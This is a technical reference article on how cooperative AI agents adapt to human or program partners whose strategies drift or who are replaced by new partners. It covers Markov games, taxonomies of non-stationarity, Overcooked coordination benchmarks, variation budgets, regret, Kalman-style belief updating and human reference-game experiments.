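# Adapting to human partners who change: strategy drift, new partners and non-stationarity in cooperative AI

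## What makes a partner non-stationary?

In cooperative artificial intelligence, a partner is non-stationary when the rule by which it chooses actions changes over time. The partner is a person or program that shares a task with the agent, the AI system being designed, and whose behaviour the agent does not control. People rarely follow a fixed rule. A cook who has worked ten shifts beside a kitchen robot moves differently than on the first morning (strategy drift), and a different cook may arrive for the eleventh shift (partner introduction). *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes human teammates as varied and often suboptimal, and notes that their approach can shift within a single interaction.

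In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Standard methods assume that the rules of the agent's world stay the same.

### One agent in a fixed world

The usual model of such a world is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

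*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) identifies stationarity as the key assumption of this model, meaning that transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. Proofs that learning works depend on this assumption. The classic algorithm Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action in each state leads to. With suitable settings and infinitely many tries of every action in every state, these estimates converge to the correct values, but only if the environment is stationary.

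### Folding the partner into the world

A second player turns the process into a two-player cooperative Markov game. The next state now depends on both players' actions through the transition function T(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the agent's action and b is the partner's. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reward function R(s, a, b) that both players share, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The agent's best policy now depends on the partner's policy, and the policy that earns the most reward with a given partner policy is called a best response.

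For the agent, the partner's behaviour is part of the world. Let πₜ(b | s) be the partner's policy at time t. The agent chooses a but not b, so it faces an average over everything the partner might do:

Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πₜ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

For each possible b, the formula multiplies the probability that the partner takes b by the probability that a and b together lead to s′, and adds up the products. The result has the form of an ordinary single-agent transition function. Rewards can be averaged over the partner's actions in the same way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) placed a learned model of a human player inside a game, treated its choices as part of the game's dynamics, and trained their agent as if it were alone.

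T describes the task and does not change over time, but Pₜ depends on πₜ and changes whenever πₜ changes. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026) separate the two explicitly in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*. A parameter κ sets the other agent's behaviour, such as its aggressiveness, while the physics, rewards and starting positions do not depend on κ. Each value of κ still gives the learner a different decision process. The effect compounds because a different move by the other agent now leads to different states later, where both agents choose again.

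*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected reward can rise or fall when its partner changes, even if the agent's own policy stays fixed. The convergence guarantees of single-agent learning then no longer hold. Carroll and colleagues kept their human model constant and listed this as a limitation, since real people learn as they play.

A partner can act randomly and still be stationary. If the partner tosses the same coin at every step, Pₜ stays constant, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent algorithms suffice in that case. A partner can also react to the agent without changing strategy. Tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the other player did last, produces different moves at different times by one constant rule, and the agent's environment becomes stationary again if the state includes the previous round's moves. So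 a partner sometimes appears to change because the agent's description of the state leaves something out. One family of methods tries to supply the missing information with a latent strategy, a short vector of numbers inferred from the partner's behaviour.

### Two people in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they block each other and each earns 0. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) use the same payoff rule, with any number of actions, to prove the main result of *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*.

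Let the partner keep left with probability p. An agent that keeps left with probability q then passes with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

This rises with q when p is above 0.5 and falls with q when p is below 0.5. The best response therefore switches between "always left" and "always right" at p = 0.5.

Suppose p starts at 0.9 and later falls to 0.3. An agent that learned to keep left now passes 30% of the time instead of 90%. If it switches to the right, it passes 70% of the time. It cannot get back to 90% because the partner has also become less predictable. The corridor has not changed, since matching choices still lead to a pass, but Pₜ(pass | left) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3.

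Some changes in a partner don't change the agent's best response. If p had fallen only to 0.6, the agent would have lost a third of its successes and could have done nothing about it, since left would still be the better side. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues account for this in their framework with a function that groups together beliefs about other agents that lead to the same best response.

When the best response does flip, ordinary learning can be slow to follow. An agent might estimate p as the plain average of all its observations, starting with 100 encounters at p = 0.9, about 90 of them to the left. After n more encounters at p = 0.3, its average is about (90 + 0.3n)/(100 + n), which falls to 0.5 only at n = 200. Over those 200 encounters the agent passes about 60 times, whereas an immediate switch would have given about 140. The delay grows with the length of the history, so 1,000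 encounters with the old behaviour take 2,000 with the new one to undo.

### Conventions

Keeping left and keeping right are conventions. They work equally well, but only if both partners follow the same one. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes this as arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that conventions are "up to us", in that neither human nature nor the rest of the world settles them. In machine learning, *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that earn a high joint reward when paired with one another. This definition allows some conventions to earn higher rewards than others, and a flexible policy to belong to several.

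Real corridors have conventions too. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* cites an experiment in France in which 81% of people stepped to the right to avoid each other, and reports that more than 95% did so in a virtual corridor in Switzerland. Pedestrians in Japan keep left, according to measurements in *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model*. An agent trained in French corridors that then met a Japanese pedestrian would have to switch sides immediately, with no gradual drift to learn from.

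### Cooperating with strangers

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of building agents that cooperate without joint training or an agreed protocol. The designer controls one agent, cannot rewrite its teammates' policies, and may assume a common objective. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. Mirsky and colleagues list adapting to changes during the interaction as one of its four main subtasks.

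Zero-shot coordination allows less time to adapt. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) consider agents that are trained separately and then paired once, with no chance to update their policies after training. In their example, two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who had trained together would settle on a 1-point lever, but strangers cannot know which one. Guessing among the nine scores 0.11 on average, while picking the tenth scores 0.9 if both players see that it stands out. Mirsky and colleagues instead treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. The time limit matters more when a partner changes, because a policy that cannot update can adapt only through the way it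 uses its memory of the interaction so far.

### Self-play and populations of partners

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself and so maximises J(π, π), the expected return of a policy paired with itself. Self-play produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker, where an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show that a teammate's mistake can hurt. In the competitive tree, an agent that plans for 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative tree, an agent that plans for 8 points with a perfect teammate gets 1, the worst outcome available, when the teammate errs.

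Self-play also produces private conventions. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) observe that people who reason independently often arrive at compatible policies, while agents trained independently through self-play often do not.

Training against a population replaces the single copy with many partners. The designer first trains a pool of partner policies and freezes them, then trains the agent to maximise its average return with a partner drawn at random from the pool. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built their pool from 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point, and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The different starting points produced different conventions, and the saved stages provided a range of skill.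 Without the untrained and half-trained partners, the agent delivered 4.7 dishes per game with a model of a human player, down from 10.6.

Training with a frozen pool prepares an agent for partner introduction much more directly than for drift. In the corridor, if half the pool always keeps left and the other half always keeps right, an agent without memory cannot beat a 50% success rate. An agent with memory can guess at the first encounter, copy what the partner did, and pass every time after that. But because no partner ever changes sides, nothing in training rewards the agent for checking again. Its behaviour when a partner does switch depends on how its network happens to generalise.

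### Overcooked

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from Overcooked, a two-player cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapted for research from a commercial video game. Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers use it to study zero-shot coordination. Two chefs move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players the same 20 points. At each step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

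The five standard kitchens differ in how much one chef's success depends on the other's habits. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training ten self-play agents per kitchen and comparing each agent's score when paired with itself to its score when paired with the other nine, a test known as cross-play.

| Kitchen | What it demands | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
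|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a small shared space | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Taking the jobs that suit one's own side | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving round a ring without blocking each other | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | A joint plan, since neither chef can serve alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

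Coordination Ring resembles the corridor problem. Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents there would move only clockwise or only anticlockwise for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

Gessler and colleagues think these gaps arise mainly because an unfamiliar partner brings agents into situations they never met in training, and they doubt that clashing conventions explain most of them. To test this, they started training games from states that had come up in cross-play, while each agent still played only with itself. The gap in Forced Coordination shrank from 61 points to 8, which strongly supports their explanation. In Coordination Ring, where direction of travel matters, it shrank from 118 to 71, so much of the problem remained.

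The small gaps also need careful interpretation. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) points out that in kitchens where one chef can do most of the work, a high score may involve hardly any cooperation. Such a score is weak evidence that an agent has adapted to anyone. A gap of 2 points in Cramped Room also doesn't mean that an agent can work with any partner. Gessler and colleagues found that when people left plates on several counters there, trained agents from the earlier benchmark stood in corners or picked up and put down the same onion.

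## What kinds of non-stationarity does multi-agent learning distinguish?

To adapt to a changing partner, an agent must assume something about how the partner changes. Researchers in game theory, reinforcement learning and bandit problems (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs) have made different assumptions, often without stating them. The 2017 survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, the classic attempt to bring these assumptions together, sorts algorithms by how fast the other agent adapts, what the learner can observe, and how the learner handles those changes. It calls every other agent an "opponent", even a teammate.

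### Rules that produce policies

The taxonomy starts from the policy-generating function, written τ, which maps a partner's history of observations to the policy it uses next:

τ: Hᵗ → Π

The policy-generating function τ maps a history in Hᵗ, the set of possible histories up to time t, to a policy in Π, the set of policies. For a walker who always keeps left, τ returns the same policy for every history. If the walker instead grows less sure of the left side with every collision, τ returns a slightly different policy after each one. Q-learning is also a policy-generating function, since it turns a record of rewards into a policy.

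A partner's policy can change every day while τ stays the same, and an agent that knew τ could predict the changes. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, use the term higher-order stationarity for a similar assumption, that the way things change stays fixed. The agent cannot see τ, so Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give it a belief, which assigns a probability to each τ it considers possible. The agent may also have to estimate the partner's history, because the partner may have seen things the agent did not.

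### How fast the partner changes

The survey distinguishes three grades of adaptation. With no adaptation, τ(hᵗ) = π for every history. With slow adaptation, some small number ε limits every step:

d(τ(hᵗ⁺¹), τ(hᵗ)) < ε for all t, with ε much smaller than 1

Here d is a distance between policies. With abrupt adaptation there is no such limit, so the partner can switch to an unrelated strategy from one step to the next.

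The survey suggests, for example, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in the probability of each action. If a walker's chance of keeping left falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the chance of keeping right rises by the same amount, so the distance is 0.02. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a distance of 1.2. With ε = 0.05, the small change counts as slow and the large one as abrupt.

These grades describe single steps, not the pattern of change over time. For that pattern, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point to research on concept drift, the study of prediction problems whose correct answers change. Researchers in that field distinguish changes that happen suddenly, pass through intermediate stages, or alternate between old and new before settling. They also distinguish isolated deviations, which require no adaptation, and old patterns that return. Returning patterns matter for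 memory because old evidence can mislead an agent after a change and become useful again when the earlier conditions come back. Run and Ding (2026) note this in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt only through a stored record of recent experience.

### What the agent can observe

The survey also distinguishes four grades of observability. At the lowest, the agent sees only its own rewards. At the second, it also sees the other agent's actions, and at the third, that agent's payoffs too. At the highest, it knows the complete reward function from the start. In a fully cooperative game such as Overcooked, both agents receive the same payoff, so an agent that sees its partner's actions is already at the third grade.

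An Overcooked agent that saw only its rewards would learn that a soup was late. If it also saw its partner's actions, it could tell that the partner had stopped fetching plates. None of the four grades includes the partner's policy or learning rule.

### Five ways of coping in one corridor

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five categories of increasing sophistication: ignore, forget, respond to target opponents, learn opponent models, and theory of mind. They illustrate the categories with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but the corridor example shows the same differences in a cooperative task. As before, the partner keeps left 90% of the time and then changes to 30%.

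**Ignore.** Fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, plays the best response to the average of the partner's past actions. The earlier corridor example used the same plain average, which took 200 encounters to change sides.

**Forget.** An agent can forget old encounters by averaging only the most recent ones. The average typically reaches 0.5 about 20 encounters after the change with a window of 30, and after about two with a window of 3. But short windows are noisy. If a steady partner keeps left 60% of the time, a window of 3 points to the wrong side 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for a window of 30. Another group of algorithms in this category adjusts the speed of learning instead. They "win or learn fast", making large updates when losing and small ones when winning.

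**Respond to target opponents.** The designer decides in advance which partners the agent should expect. Suppose the agent knows both strategies, 90% left and 30% left, and initially assigns a 1% probability to its partner having switched. A step to the right is seven times as likely under the second strategy (0.7 against 0.1), so three in a row multiply the odds of a switch by 343, to about 3.5 to 1, and the agent changes sides. This is much faster than forgetting, but it depends on the designer's list of strategies. If the partner strictly alternates between left and right, the agent settles on the right and passes half the time, though someone who recognised the pattern could pass every time. A bad choice of target can also prevent cooperation. Minimax-Q assumes an opponent that tries to minimise the agent's reward, and in the corridor the safe response to such an opponent is to choose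 sides by coin toss, which lets the agent pass any partner 50% of the time.

**Learn opponent models.** The MDP-CL algorithm starts without a list. It acts randomly for a set number of rounds, builds a model of the other agent, and computes a best response. It then builds a second model from newer rounds and starts again if the two differ too much. With blocks of 20 encounters and a threshold of 0.25, estimates near 0.9 and 0.3 would trigger a restart. A related algorithm, BPR+, keeps its old models, so if the partner returned to the left, BPR+ would only have to recognise the earlier behaviour. Both algorithms need the partner's behaviour to stay the same long enough to model it.

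**Theory of mind.** The agent assumes that its partner is also modelling it. Suppose the two meet repeatedly in a corridor, and the partner has begun to copy whatever the agent did last. If the agent copies the partner too, a single collision makes both change sides at every encounter, so they keep blocking each other. An agent that expects to be copied stays on its side and passes at the next encounter. A learned model could reach the same conclusion from data if it included the previous round's moves, but it would have to go through some of these collisions first. Reasoning about the partner's reasoning takes a lot of computation, because with M models at each of ℓ levels of "I think that you think", the number of planning problems grows as M^ℓ. Ten models and three levels give about a thousand.

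In the survey's listing, five of the seven theory-of-mind methods assume an opponent that does not adapt, so more sophisticated reasoning does not mean more tolerance for change. Five of the seven methods that learn models assume abrupt changes, while most methods that forget assume slow ones.

### When everyone learns at once

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) reviews later methods that use neural networks. It attributes the problem to simultaneous learning, in which each agent's update changes the environment for the others. Its example is repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then turns to rock, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Such cycles can also arise when agents share a goal, as in the corridor dance.

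One remedy is a centralised critic. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are. During training, a centralised critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. This helps because the task's transition function T takes the partner's action as an input, so T stays the same while the partner learns. Some instability remains because the critic's estimates also cover later steps, which depend on the partner's changing policy. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each actor uses only its own observations.

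Another remedy alters experience replay, the practice of storing past experiences and learning from them repeatedly. When other agents change, stored experiences no longer reflect how those agents behave. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each experience by the probability of the partner's action under its current policy, divided by the action's probability when the experience was recorded. If the corridor partner used to go left 90% of the time and now does so 30% of the time, a stored step to the left gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and a stored step to the right gets 0.7/0.1, or seven. Papoudakis and colleagues report that this correction significantly improved independent Q-learning in a task from the video game StarCraft.

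The review classes replay correction as decentralised because each agent learns separately, but the correction weights require the partner's action probabilities both when the experience was stored and when it is replayed. A designer who trains all the agents together has these probabilities, but a human partner cannot supply them. A critic trained alongside simulated partners also does not correct an actor that later meets someone different. According to the review, shaping methods such as LOLA, which take the other agent's next learning step into account, need that agent's internal parameters.

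Papoudakis and colleagues also identify gaps that matter for new partners. They consider it too strong to assume that an agent can see others' observations and actions after training, and none of the techniques they review had been tested with a changing number of agents. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest treating each agent's arrival or departure as a switch in the environment. In *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say that ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination are the settings that address changing teams, but think this work still fits most real applications poorly.

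### Changes that the agent causes

Non-stationarity also differs in whether the partner changes because of the agent, which speed and observability don't capture. Chandak and colleagues call it passive when outside factors cause the changes, active when the agent's own past actions cause them, and hybrid when both do.

They illustrate the difference with a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which reduces the later rewards of both options. If each day of running cuts all later rewards by 5%, a robot that always runs earns about 80 in the first ten days, the same as one that always walks. After 30 days, the running robot has earned 157 and the walking robot 240. A method that assumes passive change keeps choosing to run, because running has the higher reward on any given day, and this keeps reducing the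 later rewards.

A partner can also change because of how the agent behaves. If an agent always gives way in the corridor, the other person may stop looking where they are going, and the agent then has to give way even more often. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the hybrid case as less common in research but probably the most representative of real applications, since an agent can influence how others learn without controlling it.

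### The sources of change compared

Run and Ding classify non-stationarity by what changes, how the change unfolds, and how much of it the agent can observe. They exclude multi-agent adaptation, where it also matters whether the partner is changing in response to the agent. The table is this reference's own synthesis of these distinctions.

| Source of change | What changes | Does it react to the agent? | How fast? | What can the agent observe? | Which remedy assumes it? |
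|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous learners | Every learner's policy | Yes, through each update | Usually small steps, throughout training | Potentially everything, if one designer trains them all | Centralised critics, corrected replay |
| Shaping learners | A policy chosen to steer the agent's learning | Yes, deliberately | Over many updates | Actions, but rarely the intention | Shaping methods, theory of mind |
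| Switching among fixed strategies | Which strategy is in use | Sometimes | Abruptly, then stable for a while | Actions, but not the name of the strategy | Target lists, context detection |
| Slow drift | One partner's habits | Often in part | By less than ε per interaction | Actions, with the trend hidden in noise | Windows and discounting |
| A new partner | The whole policy, and perhaps skill | Usually not at arrival | At once | Often the arrival, but not the strategy | Population training, ad hoc teamwork |
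| A changed task | Transitions or rewards | Usually not | At any speed | Outcomes, and sometimes an announcement | Continual learning, change-point detection |

Different kinds of non-stationarity can look the same to the agent. If its success on the left falls from 90% to 30%, the partner may have changed sides, or someone may have parked a cart there. The agent can't tell which from its rewards alone, but it can if it also sees the partner's steps. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes changes in the environment from changes in teammates who are still learning.

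One working relationship can also move between rows. For example, a person's strategy may drift for months before a colleague replaces them. Some researchers therefore model human change on two levels, within and between people.

### Putting a number on change

A variation budget measures non-stationarity as the total amount of change over time. According to *Hedging the Drift* (2019), the idea goes back to work by Besbes and colleagues in 2014. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, applies it to a learner that treats another agent as part of its world. If Pₑ and Rₑ are the transitions and expected rewards that the learner faces in episode e, the budget over E episodes is

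V_E = Σ (from e = 2 to E) [ max over s, a of Σ_s′ |Pₑ(s′ | s, a) − Pₑ₋₁(s′ | s, a)| + max over s, a of |Rₑ(s, a) − Rₑ₋₁(s, a)| ]

For each pair of consecutive episodes, the formula takes the largest change for any state and action in outcome probabilities and in rewards, and adds the two. The total is zero only if outcome probabilities and rewards never change.

If the partner's chance of keeping left in the corridor changes by 0.01, the chance of passing on the left also changes by 0.01, the chance of being blocked changes by 0.01 the other way, and the expected reward changes by 0.01. The step therefore adds 0.03 to the budget. After 100 such steps in the same direction, a partner who always kept left always keeps right, and the budget is 3. Making the same change in one jump also uses a budget of 3. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) names this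 ability to cover both slow and abrupt change as the main advantage of the measure.

It is also a limitation, because very different partners can have the same budget. The table below follows four partners over 101 encounters.

| Partner's chance of keeping left | Largest step | Number of changes | Budget V_E | Times the best response flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 1 |
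| Jumps once from 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Wobbles between 0.90 and 0.89 | 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Alternates between 1 and 0 | 1 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

The wobbling partner uses as much of the budget as the one who changes sides, but the agent never needs to respond to the wobbling. *Hedging the Drift* points out that counting changes has a different fault, because a tiny change counts as much as a complete reversal.

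A small change can also have a disproportionate effect. Malenfant describes a task in which an agent must find a key, reach a door and open it. If the partner starts fetching the key, the agent's successful attempts no longer all include finding it, and the agent loses a routine it could have reused. The paper gives definitions and proof sketches but leaves estimating V_E from experience to future work.

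To measure the effect of change, researchers use regret, the reward an agent loses compared with some benchmark. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines dynamic regret as the loss compared with the best policy at each moment. With the partner who drifts from left to right, an agent that always keeps left passes about 51 times out of 101, and one that changes sides halfway passes about 76 times. The first agent's dynamic regret is therefore about 25. Its regret against the best single fixed policy is zero, because always keeping right would have done no better.

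*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions. Over K episodes, regret grows at most like the smaller of √K + (CK)^(1/3) and √(LK), ignoring constants and logarithms. C measures how far the opponent's policies stray in total from one fixed policy, and L is the number of policy switches plus one. For 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 100 for a fixed opponent and about 141 for one that switches once, and it can exceed 500 for one that switches every episode. The algorithm does not need C or L in advance.

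But the benchmark in this guarantee is only the reward that the learner could secure against the worst of the policies its opponent used. For the partner who drifts all the way from left to right, that is a 50% pass rate, which the learner could achieve by tossing a coin. Guarantees on dynamic regret use a more demanding benchmark, but they require limits on the total change. *Hedging the Drift* assumes that the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A partner who keeps drifting back and forth by 0.01 at every encounter violates that assumption, because the total change grows in proportion to the number of encounters.

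## How do a drifting person and a new one differ from a learning opponent?

A variation budget measures how much a partner changes, but it does not distinguish between a person whose habits are slowly shifting and a new person. Both differ from the learning algorithms that most multi-agent methods are designed for as partners. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) separates these cases with a two-level model of change.

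### Strategies and the rules that change them

In their running example, a robot arm and a person build towers side by side. Each adds one block per interaction, and the robot earns more if its tower matches the person's. The person follows a strategy z, such as adding an orange block, and keeps to it until the interaction ends. Before the next interaction, the person may move to a new strategy:

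z(i+1) = f_p(z(i), τ(i))

Here z(i) is the person's strategy in interaction i, and τ(i) is the robot's record of the states, actions and rewards at every time step of that interaction. (Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use τ for the policy-generating function.) The function f_p is the person's latent dynamics, the rule that leads from one strategy to the next, and p identifies the person. One person may ignore the robot and always build the same tower. Another may copy the robot's last block, and a competitive person may avoid that block. The robot does not observe z or p.

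A partner can change in three ways. Suppose a person copies the colour of the robot's last block, and the robot switches from green to orange. One interaction later, the person switches to orange. The strategy z has changed but f_p has not, so a robot that has learned the rule can predict the change. It can also steer the person by placing the colour that is easiest for it to reach. Later, the same person gets bored with matching and starts to avoid the robot's colour. Now f_p has changed, and when the robot places orange, the person is less likely to. Finally, a colleague takes over at the end of the shift, with a favourite colour and a way of reacting that are both new to the robot.

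A typical learning opponent, such as a Q-learning program, changes only in the first way, so one f_p covers its whole history.

The model simplifies people by holding z constant within an interaction, but a cook who switches plans halfway through a game uses two strategies in one interaction. A designer can treat each dish as a separate interaction, though each record then contains less evidence.

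### When a changed person is like a stranger

Parekh and Losey treat a person who adopts a new rule the same way as a new person. In both cases the robot faces a new p from a distribution over partners, and nobody tells it when the switch happens. *RILI*, an earlier paper on the same algorithm (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), calls the two cases "equivalent from the ego agent's point of view".

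The equivalence holds only if the robot has no sign that someone new has arrived, and a person who changes is no more like their earlier self than a stranger is. In a workplace the first condition often fails, because a login, a face or a shift plan reveals who is present. The second might hold for a worker who comes back from a training course with a completely different method, but it is less plausible for someone who has only become a little less patient with the robot.

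The distinction also affects what the robot can conclude about people it has not met. Parekh and Losey derive a lower bound on the robot's expected reward with future partners, which tightens as the robot encounters more distinct dynamics. They count one person who changed ten times the same as ten people. But the bound assumes that these dynamics are a sample from the whole population. If one person's successive rules resemble each other, ten changes in that person are weaker evidence about a new partner than ten different people would be.

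### How much weight should the newest observation get?

A small calculation shows why drift and a new arrival call for different responses. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let x be how far left of centre a person walks in the corridor, scaled so that the population has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In each interaction the agent observes y, which is x plus random noise with variance 1. Between interactions, the person's habit x moves by a random step with variance 0.01, so a typical step is 0.1.

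A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. It keeps an estimate m and a variance v, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Each observation changes them as follows:

K = v / (v + 1)

m becomes m + K(y − m)

v becomes (1 − K)v + 0.01

K is the weight given to the newest observation. The 1 in its formula is the noise variance, and the 0.01 in the last line is the drift the agent expects before the next interaction.

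With a new partner, the agent knows only what the population is like. It starts at m = 0 and v = 1, so K = 1/2 and the first observation gets 50% of the weight. The weight on the newest observation falls to 34% at the second interaction, 18% at the fifth and 12% at the tenth. With a partner the agent has known for a long time, v settles where each observation removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. Solving v = v/(v + 1) + 0.01 gives v ≈ 0.105 and K ≈ 0.095, so the newest observation gets about 10% of the weight.

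The agent should therefore discount old evidence when its partner drifts. At K ≈ 0.095, an observation loses half its weight about every seven interactions. If a new partner arrives, the agent should instead drop its estimate of the previous partner and return to what it knows about people in general.

An agent's estimates are worse if it mistakes a new partner for a drifting one, or the reverse. Suppose the agent's estimate for the old partner is 1.5, and the new partner's true value is −0.5, on the other side of the corridor. If the agent treats the new partner as the old one drifting, 37% of the gap remains after ten interactions, and on average it still places the person left of centre, at about 0.24. An agent that restarts from the population average reaches about −0.46 in the same time. If an agent instead treats a familiar partner as new at every interaction, its average squared error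 is 0.5, about five times the 0.095 it could achieve by remembering.

By the same calculation, treating a changed person like a stranger is exact only if the old habit carries no information about the new habit. Suppose a person's habit jumps to a new value that has correlation ρ with the old one, which the agent knew exactly. The best starting estimate is then ρ times the old value, with variance 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0, this is the same as for a new person. At ρ = 0.5, the agent should start halfway between the old value and the population average and give the next observation 43% of the weight.

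Mirsky and colleagues describe handling teammates who may change type by letting the agent's beliefs decay towards its priors over time. This suits a partner who may have been replaced without notice, but works less well for a familiar person with an unusual but steady habit, because it keeps pulling the estimate back towards the average person.

An agent can also combine a good starting point with fast updating. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) did this for simulated household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. A large network, pretrained on many simulated preferences, sets the starting values of a much smaller model, which then learns from each correction the person makes. The small model started out more accurate than small models not initialized this way. Whether preferences stayed the same or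 drifted, it also performed about as well as a large network that kept learning during the task, and it needed only a fraction of the computation.

### How people treat familiar and unfamiliar partners

People seem to do something similar in conversation. In a repeated reference game, a speaker describes abstract figures so that a listener can pick out the right one. Early descriptions are long, such as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", but after three to six repetitions the same pair may need only "martini". In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers returned to longer descriptions before shortening them again.

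Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain this with a hierarchical model, in which beliefs about one partner depend on beliefs about a whole community:

P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) P(φ_k | Θ) P(Θ)

φ_k is what partner k takes words to mean, Θ describes what members of the community tend to share, and D_k is the record of conversations with partner k. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For a stranger there is no D_k, so the speaker relies on Θ. With a familiar partner, D_k increasingly outweighs it. The model also gives older evidence less weight, and Hawkins and colleagues note that such a discount follows if each partner's use of words is allowed to shift a little over time. These are the same two operations as in the corridor calculation.

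To test the model, they recruited 92 people online and divided them into 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members, and pairs took turns as speaker and listener. Coloured avatars showed when the partner had changed. Descriptions became shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again at each swap, as in the 1992 experiment. But the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first description for the previous one.

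This combination rules out two simpler accounts. If speakers kept one set of expectations for everyone, their descriptions would not lengthen when they switched partners. In simulations of that account, agreement on labels within pairs also fell from 99% to 85% after the first swap, but it did not fall this way in the experiment. If speakers started from nothing with every partner, their opening descriptions would not get shorter from one partner to the next. Practice with the figures probably doesn't explain the shortening either. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people repeatedly described the same items for an imaginary partner, and their descriptions did not shrink.

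Conventions carried over more easily in this setting because all four members of a group had been talking to one another. By the third pairing, a new partner had often picked up the same labels from someone else. An agent that learns about people in one factory can't assume that a newcomer from another factory shares their conventions.

### What a learning opponent provides and a person does not

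Much of multi-agent learning relies on assumptions that hold for programs but fail for people.

- People allow few interactions. Parekh and colleagues note that retraining their robot from scratch can take thousands of interactions with one new partner. In Parekh and Losey's tower-building study, each person had 30.
- People do not train jointly with the agent. A designer can run two programs together for as long as necessary, but a person arrives with habits from elsewhere and leaves when the shift ends.
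- Their learning rule is unknown. Some methods need the other agent's update rule, or assume that it acts as a leader, a follower or an expert. Parekh and Losey regard such assumptions as too restrictive for people, who react to the same robot in different ways.
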